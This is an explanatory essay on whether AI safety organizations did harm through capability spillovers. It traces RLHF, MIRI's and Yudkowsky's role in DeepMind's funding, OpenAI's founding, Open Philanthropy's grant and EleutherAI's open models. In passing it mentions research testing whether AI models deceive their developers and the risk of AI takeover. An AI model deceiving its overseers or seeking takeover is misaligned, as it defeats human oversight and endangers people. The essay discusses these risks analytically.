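# Counting capability spillovers and harms in the track records of AI safety organizations

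## What it means to say a safety organization did harm

AI safety organizations are research institutes, nonprofits and company teams that try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. For about a decade, critics have accused several of them of doing harm by helping companies build powerful AI sooner or by making risky products look safer than they were. Many of these critics work in the field.

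In the late 2010s, researchers at OpenAI who worried about controlling future AI worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. They saw it as a step toward supervising systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI later used the technique in ChatGPT, whose launch in November 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, treats this as a leading case of safety researchers pushing AI forward. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF.

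Six organizations come up repeatedly in these disputes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and meant to build advanced AI before it turned to making such AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, studied threats to human survival. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, and publishes training data and open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests models for dangerous abilities and measures how long a task they can complete on their own. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive their developers and users. Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, cost and performance of AI models and publishes the trends. The companies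 that critics say benefited are mostly the frontier labs, which train the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Spillovers, counterfactuals and net impact

A capability spillover is an increase in what AI systems can do, or in the money and people devoted to building them, that results from work meant to make AI safer. Acceleration is how much sooner an action makes advanced AI arrive. A large spillover can cause little acceleration. Suppose a safety team publishes a training technique in January that a rival would have published in October. In the simplest case, the team has brought advanced AI forward by at most nine months, and by much less if a shortage of chips was what was limiting progress.

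The counterfactual is what would have happened if the organization had not acted, including what the rival would have done in October. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside, performs CPR and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. The victim would have recovered fully in the paramedics' care, so the bystander's only effect compared with the counterfactual is the spinal injury, even though onlookers see a life saved.

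Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same thing. A surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations has not saved a hundred extra lives if another surgeon would have taken the job. People at frontier labs make the same argument about harm when they say that someone else would have built a system anyway. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours backed away from its earlier enthusiasm for the idea. It noted that when a good candidate turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves the post empty. It also listed ignoring direct harm as one way people misuse the argument.

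Net impact puts these pieces together. It is an organization's benefits minus its harms, both measured against the counterfactual:

net impact = (benefits with the organization − benefits without it) − (harms with the organization − harms without it)

An organization's harms and benefits should both be counted net of what would have happened anyway. A defender who discounts the harm of a model release because a rival would soon have released the same model has to apply the same discount to the organization's safety research, if somebody else would soon have done that too.

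### Four separate claims

A critic who says that a safety organization did harm may mean that its work had some bad effect, that the effect was large, that it outweighed the benefits, or that the organization should have foreseen it. Critics often don't separate these claims, which need different evidence. Showing a bad effect requires tracing how the work caused it, for example through a company's use of a published technique. The size of the effect depends on what would have happened without the work. Whether it outweighed the benefits depends on how valuable the organization's research was and on how bad it is for advanced AI to come sooner, which people dispute. Whether the organization should have foreseen it depends on what the staff knew and argued at the time. The amount of damage doesn't by itself show whether an organization was reckless, because it also depends on luck.

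Ngo's essay makes a more confident claim about conduct than about outcomes. It is among the harshest accounts of the field's record, but he says he is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to reason on that scale. He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls "pessimization", cannot be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable. He allows that some of the old arguments for speeding up language models may have been reasonable at the time, but thinks it much more likely that people were rationalizing what they already wanted to do. This is an inference about motives, which is harder to check than his account of who built what.

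Some people accept that safety work did harm, possibly a lot, without concluding that the field should not have done it. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) takes seriously the worry that safety work sped up AI, but still puts the probability that the field has been net positive so far at about 60%, an estimate he says he holds very loosely. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which was for years the field's largest funder, as saying he has to live with the possibility that his ultimate impact will turn out negative.

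### How harm is said to travel

The alleged harms travel by at least six routes.

- Ideas and introductions. A talk, an essay or a meeting with an investor can turn a person toward building advanced AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had earlier given talks warning about the risks of the technology.
- Released models and data. Others can build on them for purposes the publisher never intended, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. This is the complaint against EleutherAI.
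- Techniques. RLHF is the usual example. Schmied notes that people now raise the same worry about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and about evaluations.
- Credibility. A company gains legitimacy, the appearance of having been responsibly checked, when an outside evaluator takes part. In January 2023 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what had given him the confidence to release its products. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, his answer included external auditors and the remark that OpenAI would "have safety organizations look at stuff".
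- Measurements. In March 2025 METR published a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which showed steady exponential growth. The 2026 essay *Have we already lost?* cites it as a reason for alarm, since the trend has held or sped up. An investor can read the same curve as a reason to buy.
- Staff. Safety programs train people whom frontier labs then hire.

The evidence on staff is recent but thin. In the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one respondent said that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs", and that this was fine but not enough. *Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic now takes a clear majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If Anthropic needs a commercial lead before it can adopt safer methods, its plan requires this concentration of talent, so the essay does not call it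 bad in itself. The concentration becomes a loss if the company is wrong about key safety questions, lets profit or status bias its reasoning, or cannot use the extra people well.

A safety organization can do harm without accelerating capabilities. Methods that give developers fine control over a model's behavior also give that control to whoever runs the model, including someone who wants to use it as a weapon. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that whether alignment efforts raise the risk of misuse is an empirical question whose answer depends on the circumstances. It recommends alignment techniques that lower the risk of an AI takeover without giving anyone such detailed control, and a short assessment of dual-use risks in every technical alignment paper. Schmied's list also includes activism that polarizes the public and regulation that backfires.

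### Why an ordinary track record misses these effects

People usually judge a research group by its output. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an inventory of the field, carefully documents Google DeepMind's safety work, naming the researchers and the funder, linking to critiques and listing fourteen outputs. Such an entry shows what a team made, but not what other companies then built with it. It also misses informal influence, such as an introduction over dinner, that produces no paper. Citations can even mislead, because a safety paper that is useful for building products will collect more of them.

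Restraint also tends to go unrecorded. In a reply to Ngo, Jan Kulveit of the research group ACS described a retreat in early 2023 where its members discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think in and building software around them to make them better agents. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken", he wrote. Kulveit is an interested party writing from memory, but the incentive he describes would exist even if his account were inaccurate.

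The track record of a safety organization also has no control group. 80,000 Hours cites Scared Straight, an American program that appeared to make children less likely to commit crimes. When evaluators compared participants with children who had not taken part, they found that the participants' crime rates had fallen more slowly, so the program had made things worse. Nobody can make that comparison for MIRI, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without it. Estimates of an organization's effect therefore rely on timing, documents and the memories of people who were there.

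### Safety research and capability research

To count spillovers from safety work, one must first decide which work was safety work. In the January 2023 interview, Altman called capability and alignment research "almost the same thing" rather than separate directions, because progress in each had helped the other. He had an obvious interest in that view. But Geoffrey Irving, who did safety research at both OpenAI and DeepMind, has written that technical safety work inside labs improves safety and also speeds up AI progress overall. He hoped the benefits would outweigh the harm and thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but found them uncomfortable to live with.

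Part of the trouble is that many safety goals include making a model more capable. A truthful model should say what it believes, be no more confident than its evidence allows, and be right, which requires capability. The same ambiguity applied to WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo recalls a colleague presenting it as alignment research because a model that can look things up might be more honest, but browsing also plainly made the model more useful.

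*Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether scores on common safety benchmarks rose with general capability and training compute across dozens of chat models. For many benchmarks the correlation was high, so a lab could report better safety scores when all it had done was train a stronger model. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The test also applies only to benchmarks, so it cannot divide all of an organization's past work into safety and capabilities.

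Ngo agrees with Altman that the distinction has lost most of its meaning, but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Altman treats the overlap as a reason not to think worse of capability researchers, while Ngo concludes that the label "alignment research" no longer gives anyone a reason to assume the work is good for the world. Working researchers seem to accept some overlap. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that they generally disagreed with the statement that alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done. The survey took place in spring 2024 and was one of two that together drew about 375 respondents, according to Berg (2024), *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The result matters for the claim about foresight because these researchers knew that spillovers could happen and thought the work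 worth doing anyway.

### What insiders counted as mistakes

For the nonprofit FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each whether the community had made any big mistakes. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. All three were founded at least partly out of concern for safety, and the worry was that they were bringing advanced AI closer and feeding a race in which companies cut corners. Three complained that the community was too cozy with the companies. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said the community's track record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

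Other complaints were more common. Nine interviewees thought the field relied too heavily on abstract theory, and eight found it too insular. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI's existence might be positive overall, because ChatGPT had given the public experience of AI and drawn policymakers' attention to it. On this view, ChatGPT's launch, the main example in the case against RLHF, was a benefit. Ajeya Cotra criticized MIRI for keeping too much secret, partly out of fear that its findings would help AI developers.

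McLean asked readers to take the results lightly. He chose interviewees who varied in opinion and background, were senior, and were easy to reach, so they do not represent the field. All of them took the idea of existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, though many interviewees criticized it. The counts are also minimums. Five people raised the existence of the three companies as a problem, but some of the other twelve may have agreed, since the subject did not come up in every conversation. The interviews are evidence that the criticism had a real following among insiders by early 2024, but not of how large that following was.

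Later surveys have focused on other topics. The February 2026 survey of 59 safety leaders covered the probability of catastrophe, the arrival date of human-level AI and where the field should put its resources, but not past mistakes. One critic of its sample guessed that the people invited account for about 30% of thinking on the subject. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?*, a 2026 poll with a panel of 14 researchers, ranged from the value of benchmarks to what advanced AI would mean for animals.

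## Early institutes and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Critics trace both DeepMind and OpenAI back to the people who first warned about superhuman AI. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. OpenAI's founders then set up their lab largely because they feared what DeepMind might do under Google's ownership. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at virtually all mental tasks. Documents from the time support some parts of this account, but others depend on the memories of people who have an interest in how it is told.

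### MIRI's early plan to build AI

Yudkowsky was 20 when he helped found the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, in 2000. He wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible and believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right. He gave up that belief within a few years, and in autobiographical essays from 2008 he treated it as a mistake that could have killed everyone if he had been able to build what he was planning.

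Through the 2000s, he and the institute still hoped to build advanced AI themselves, now with a design that would keep it friendly to humans, before somebody less careful did. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI later reasoned similarly. MIRI eventually turned to mathematical research, and later kept much of it secret to avoid helping AI developers. Its president, Nate Soares, now argues for a worldwide halt to the AI race, as he did on the podcast episode *The AI Doomers*.

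The institute's technical work did little to advance AI. The institute had a handful of staff and no large computers, and the methods behind today's models came from elsewhere. It had more effect as a meeting place. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of the institute's main donors, supported the summit. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis at length for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company, described the event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* as "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo". In 2010 it was one of the few places where someone who planned to build AGI could say so and expect a rich person to listen.

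### How DeepMind met its first investor

Shane Legg, DeepMind's other scientific founder, knew this circle before the company existed. After finishing his doctorate in 2008, he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian counterpart of Yudkowsky's institute, according to his biography on The Lecture List. The circle thus encouraged him, but the prize rewarded work he had already done under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence. His ambition also predated the prize. Legg has said that a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a much more optimistic forecaster of superhuman machines, persuaded him years earlier that they were coming.

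In 2009 Legg gave a lecture on superintelligence that Mallaby credits with the founding of DeepMind. Mallaby told Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that in the recording Legg smiled as he explained that such machines might be impossible to control. When a listener asked how anyone would stop them, Legg giggled and put the question back to the listener. Mallaby also told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Legg and Hassabis met at a safety lecture, though the more usual account is that they met as researchers in the same neuroscience unit at University College London. Both may be true, but two colleagues with the same unfashionable interest would probably have found each other without a lecture. Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17.

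Legg's ties to the safety circle mostly gave Hassabis access to people. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells Mallaby's history, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit in 2010 and introduced him there to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Mallaby left Yudkowsky out when he told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations. In that version, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and, knowing that Thiel was a strong chess player, talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight without mentioning his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made his pitch.

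These versions are compatible. Yudkowsky's introduction gave Hassabis a few minutes with Thiel, and talking about chess got him a second meeting. The evidence for the introduction is fairly good, since it comes from a historian with close access to the founders, but there is weaker evidence that DeepMind needed it. Thiel was at the same conference, so Hassabis might have approached him anyway or found another acquaintance to introduce them. If so, the institute contributed more by running the Summit than Yudkowsky did by making the introduction.

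Thiel was interested, but his firm, Founders Fund, had doubts about a company in London with no product. Mallaby says Luke Nosek, another partner, got the deal through. Nosek had championed the firm's bet on SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk. He promised to fly to London for board meetings. The firm paid $2 million for half of DeepMind.

Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, introduces Yudkowsky almost immediately, as the leading voice of doom at the moment of Altman's fame, according to the Washington Free Beacon's review, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. The review also calls Thiel a mentor to both men, so Hagey has reason to dwell on the network around Thiel, to which both belonged. Mallaby organizes his history around Hassabis, and Yudkowsky appears in it as a go-between. Hagey's readers are therefore likely to think Yudkowsky more important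 than Mallaby's readers will, even where the two books agree on the facts.

### Would DeepMind have found the money elsewhere?

Mallaby says DeepMind had "no plan B" for funding in 2010, because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. London had almost no venture capital. The closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that building AGI was a religious matter, a search for "God's algorithm". The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* attributes that phrase to one of DeepMind's early investors, so Gammon, or someone else who used it, apparently invested at some point. That weakens the claim that there was nobody else, but it doesn't show that such a person would have paid for a whole laboratory.

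Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who might have invested more if Thiel had declined. But Tallinn had become interested in AI through Yudkowsky's writing and was a major donor to MIRI, so his money would have come from the same circle. The possibility that Tallinn would have replaced Thiel's money therefore reduces Thiel's responsibility but not the circle's.

Companies began competing for neural-network researchers after Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics chips. By early 2014 Google, Facebook and Musk had all tried to buy DeepMind, which still had no product, and Google paid about $650 million. A team with the same people and ideas would have had little trouble raising $2 million by then. Assuming the founders would have kept trying without Thiel's money,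 a reasonable upper estimate is that it let DeepMind start two or three years sooner.

The investment may have made DeepMind possible rather than just bringing it forward. Hassabis had already run a video-game company that folded, and by 2013 Google or Facebook could have hired him and Legg separately. Even so, the investment affected AI in general less than it affected DeepMind. DeepMind played no part in AlexNet, and the transformer, the design behind current language models, came in 2017 from Google researchers who did not work for DeepMind. By 2013 DeepMind had an unusually strong team and a program that could play Atari games. Much of its later importance came from Google's money, which Mallaby puts at close to $1 billion a year over the following decade.

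After 2012, deep learning made large corporate AI labs close to inevitable, since the technique was useful for search, photographs and speech, and the companies that needed it were rich. It's less clear that it made a lab with the declared aim of AGI inevitable. In *Book review*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong relays Mallaby's report that by late 2012 Thiel had given up on investing more in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and AI too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre to call AI mainstream in 2012. According to Mallaby's interview with Ferriss, the other partners kept asking Hassabis what the product would be. Founders Fund put some money into the third round but pulled out of leading it at the last minute. So even after AlexNet, professional investors who already owned half of DeepMind were reluctant to fund its pursuit of AGI.

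Mallaby leans toward thinking that a race between labs would have happened anyway, and the LessWrong reviewer disagrees. The reviewer points out that, according to much of Mallaby's own evidence, Musk and Altman started the race over a quarrel with Google that had nothing to do with China, although competition with China is a common explanation. The reviewer seems right about the timing. A lab like OpenAI could have appeared later for commercial reasons, but OpenAI was founded in 2015 for more personal ones.

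### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Musk met Hassabis in 2012 through their connection to Thiel. In Mallaby's telling, Musk said he had the most important project in the world, because a settlement on Mars would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. The exchange presumably reached Mallaby from Hassabis, who later fell out with Musk, and it reads like a story he has told many times. Other evidence supports the outline. Musk bought a small stake in DeepMind, boasted of it to Google's co-founder Larry Page, and tried to buy the whole company when Google did. Hassabis turned him down, partly because Musk could not supply the computers.

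If this account is right, Thiel's $2 million also contributed to OpenAI, because it led to the meeting at which Musk became interested. The connection was through DeepMind's founder, and Yudkowsky had no further part in it.

Nick Bostrom, who ran FHI, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He argued that an AI much more capable than people could take control of the future, and that the first project to build one might gain a lead that nobody could overcome. The book drew on years of discussion with Yudkowsky and others, and it gave their concerns the authority of an Oxford professor. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and said AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In early 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject. According to NonZero Newsletter, Altman's writing that year expressed the fear that a superintelligence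 might discard the human species, and one of the main attractions he saw was that it might help people upload their minds and live forever in computers.

Musk had been talking about the danger since he met Hassabis two years earlier, so it is easy to overrate the book's influence on him. The dates fit Altman better, since he praised the book in February and proposed a lab in May. But even for him the book was more likely one influence among several, and it contained no advice to start a company. Bostrom's idea of a decisive lead could support opposite plans. Hassabis hoped to gather the best scientists into one careful project, while Musk thought the world should fear a single project under Hassabis.

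The best evidence about OpenAI's founding is the correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). He suggested that Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran, start a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he sent Musk a plan for a lab that would create the first general AI and treat safety as a primary requirement. Musk agreed, and they announced OpenAI that December.

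Musk expressed the same fear in later messages. In a 2016 email, which Tom's Hardware also quotes, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if a company with a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. This is consistent with the earlier emails, but he wrote it after the launch, so it cannot prove why he joined. PC Gamer found that Hassabis was one of the largest themes in the documents from the case.

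Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk testified that OpenAI grew out of an argument in which Page called him a "specieist" for caring more about humans than about AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), pretrial evidence showed Musk and Altman agreeing in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook. OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaim that its one mission since then had been to make sure AGI benefits all of humanity. The two sides disagreed about who had betrayed its mission, but both said they had started the lab to make AI safer or better for people.

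Neither side had much reason to deny that, and neither was likely to confess vanity to a jury. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes documents in which power struggles soon took over, and by 2017 OpenAI executives were worried that Musk "could become a dictator". Mallaby, who thinks Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century, says Altman offered him a virtuous rival to Google just after Musk had failed to buy DeepMind. Whatever Musk's motives were, talk of safety also helped OpenAI recruit its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who was a leading researcher at Google. In the emails, the founders reassured each other that Sutskever agreed Google wasn't virtuous and would join them.

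After deliberating for two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not rule on what the founders had intended, though the case gave historians the emails.

The evidence that fear of Google and DeepMind drove OpenAI's founding is strong, because Altman wrote about that fear before there was a company to defend. The evidence that safety writers caused the fear is moderate. Very little in the correspondence shows that Yudkowsky or MIRI played a direct part, and Altman's email of May 2015 mentions neither.

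### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI is a separate question from OpenAI's founding, since it came more than a year later. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. It said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. In the announcement, Open Philanthropy also said it disagreed with how OpenAI had described the risks at its launch, especially its emphasis on spreading AI widely. It disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei.

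OpenAI says Musk gave it less than $45 million in its nonprofit years and other donors gave more than $90 million in total (Fortune, 2024). If those totals include the whole grant, Open Philanthropy's $30 million was at most a third of the money from donors other than Musk and somewhat more than a fifth of the total. That was a serious contribution to a young lab. Musk had promised early on to cover whatever others did not provide, up to $1 billion, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI would have lacked the money without the grant. But he left in 2018 and gave far less than he had promised, so the $30 million may have been harder to replace than it looked in 2017.

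The grant soon became small next to OpenAI's other funding. From 2019 Microsoft committed billions of dollars, and Fortune (2023) links that deal to the nonprofit's need for money and computers. The grant probably did not determine whether OpenAI survived to build its later models. It may have mattered more as an endorsement, because it showed young researchers that the largest funder of AI safety work considered OpenAI a respectable place to work.

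The grant's effect is also hard to establish. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. Helen Toner, a successor from the same community, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Defenders can say that the seat gave people worried about safety a real vote at a crucial moment, though critics can reply that the dismissal they voted for didn't last.

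### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

On February 3, 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many of "us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when the subject was far outside mainstream opinion, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI (post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

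Altman framed this as praise, adding that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, drops the "might" and says Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel. Altman praised him because he thought it safest for AGI to come soon and develop gradually. People who quote the post as an admission of harm accept Altman's account of what happened but reject his view that it was good.

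Altman's account also calls for caution, because he was an interested witness. Yudkowsky had become one of his most prominent critics, and would be easier to dismiss if he had helped to start the company. Microsoft had announced another large investment in OpenAI less than two weeks before Altman gave the account. It also suited Altman to present the lab as the natural result of worrying about AI rather than of ambition and rivalry with Google. His honesty was a central issue in the 2026 trial. Several witnesses depicted him as dishonest, and he answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Fortune (2026), which also noted that OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public.

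He has also been inconsistent about this kind of credit. When Hagey was writing his biography, he complained about the "warping of history" that happens when one person gets the credit for a company or a movement. By that standard, his post about Yudkowsky also warps history.

Some claims in Altman's post are better supported than others. Altman had no part in DeepMind's funding and was presumably repeating what he had heard, but Mallaby's research supports his claim about it. He does know why he helped start OpenAI, but he wrote the post almost eight years later, and the documents from 2015 point to Google as the reason. Yudkowsky may have shaped his thinking earlier, through essays and mutual friends, and an email to Musk would not show that. Even so, calling Yudkowsky "critical" to OpenAI's founding looks too strong given the record. Nothing supports the claim that Yudkowsky did more than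 anyone else. Hinton's group showed that deep learning worked, and Google paid for most of DeepMind's research.

In a Twitter thread about the social status of billionaires, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that for anyone involved in it, this harm outweighed everything else they had done in their lives. Less than two months after Altman's post, Yudkowsky predicted in *Time* magazine that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

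If the launch of OpenAI did as much damage as Yudkowsky says, then even a small share of the responsibility for it could outweigh most of the good done by AI safety, the field he helped create. Some of that responsibility would fall on people who only made the subject popular, though how to divide it between a writer, a funder and the founders is a separate problem. Yudkowsky can dispute how much influence he had on OpenAI, and the emails support him on that, but he cannot easily hold that OpenAI was catastrophic and also that his influence on it would not matter.

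### Whether worried founders were better than the alternatives

The main defense of these founders is that somebody was going to build advanced AI, and it was better for people who understood the danger to do it. If everyone cautious avoids a risky line of research, the people who remain will be less cautious than average. On this view, Yudkowsky did good by introducing Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, because otherwise the leading lab of the 2010s would have been run by people who had never thought about the danger.

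DeepMind's history offers some support for the view that the AI industry already had potential leaders who were less concerned about safety. Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did. Over dinner, Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as excited about those as about AI, and Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg didn't understand what he was trying to buy. When DeepMind sold to Google, Hassabis bargained for an oversight committee that he hoped would keep its AI safe and ethical. Facebook, later Meta, built its own lab under Yann LeCun, who according to Mallaby puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at zero.

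The safeguards did not last. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, heard the company's plans, and then backed OpenAI. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. The board no longer exists, Google has absorbed DeepMind completely, and Millicosm adds that it now sells military technology to the government. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists other failed attempts at control, including an independent review panel for DeepMind's health work and OpenAI's nonprofit board.

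These failures alone do not refute the defense, because a less worried founder might not have tried at all. DeepMind and OpenAI both hired safety researchers early, but critics next objected to the language-model work that some of those researchers went on to do.

A more serious problem with the defense is that it assumes each worried founder took the place of a careless one. Mallaby told Mounk that nearly every lab began with a promise to be safer than the last, which he called "a competitive safety thing". OpenAI would be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, would be safer than OpenAI. Musk had said for a decade that AI terrified him before he started xAI. None of these new labs replaced the one its founders were worried about. DeepMind carried on after 2015 with a new rival. Mallaby called his chapter on OpenAI's founding "Out of Eden", after the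 hope for a single careful project, which the founding ended. OpenAI's founders might have been more careful than the average technology executive, and the world might still have been safer with one lab fewer.

That hope may have been unrealistic, since Google already had other AI researchers and Facebook was hiring. The defense works in OpenAI's case only if a race was coming anyway, with only its participants undecided. Such a race is plausible on the evidence from 2012 to 2015 for companies selling AI products, but much less certain for companies trying to build AGI.

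Critics also say that a warning about a powerful technology advertises it. Anyone who believes AI could end humanity must first believe that it can become extremely powerful, perhaps soon. Some listeners accept that AI can become this powerful and conclude that they should own it. The clearest example is Musk, who by Mallaby's account wanted to build AI because of a remark by Hassabis about how dangerous it could be. *Eat Your Words* (2026) criticizes Altman by quoting his remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Hassabis liked to tell Mallaby that DeepMind's first office stood by the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

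Altman's email shows that the warning about AI could also lead people to build it through cold calculation, not just greed or vanity. He accepted that AI was dangerous, decided that nobody could stop its development, and concluded that the right people should build it first. Without believing the warning, he would have had no reason to hurry. MIRI had reasoned the same way in the 2000s, but it had less money and did not succeed.

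The warnings from Yudkowsky's circle probably did the most to attract builders before 2012, when few serious people discussed AGI. The circle made up a large part of that conversation and had the attention of donors who could act on it. How much its warnings mattered also depends on who else was publicizing AGI. Kurzweil was telling a far larger public that superhuman machines were coming, and his book had reached Legg before DeepMind existed. DeepMind became the most effective source of publicity in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest Go players in front of the international press.

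## EleutherAI's open models and training data

EleutherAI's influence is easier to trace than Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind and OpenAI, for which the evidence is mostly memories and emails. EleutherAI published files that anyone could download, and several of the companies that used them said so.

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 to copy GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a paper that May. OpenAI let selected users send text to GPT-3 but kept the model itself private. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account of the group by its own members, describes the early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. Leahy had previously spent about two weeks reproducing GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. People from MIRI talked him out of releasing it because it would set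 a bad precedent, according to Michaël Trazzi, who later interviewed him at length.

### What EleutherAI released

EleutherAI's first big release was the Pile, a training dataset published at the end of 2020. It holds 825 GiB (about 886 gigabytes) of text from 22 sources. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists scientific papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, YouTube subtitles, the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, and books from Bibliotik, a file-sharing site for pirated e-books. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so outsiders had nothing comparable.

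EleutherAI then released its open models. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and in those years models with more parameters were usually more capable.

| Release | Date | Parameters | A leading closed model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | DeepMind's Gopher, 280 billion |
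| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | GPT-4, size undisclosed |

Phang and colleagues report that GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the largest open English model of its design when it was released. All three were still far smaller than the best closed models.

EleutherAI never replicated GPT-3. Its biggest attempt, GPT-NeoX-20B, used about a sixth as much computing power and was clearly weaker overall. It was trained on 96 chips that the cloud company CoreWeave supplied for free. Compared with an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, it did better on 22 of 32 tests, worse on four and roughly tied on six. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B also improved much more than Meta's models when given five worked examples, and Black and colleagues suspected that their training data, the Pile, was the reason. If so, the Pile may have been a more valuable contribution than the models.

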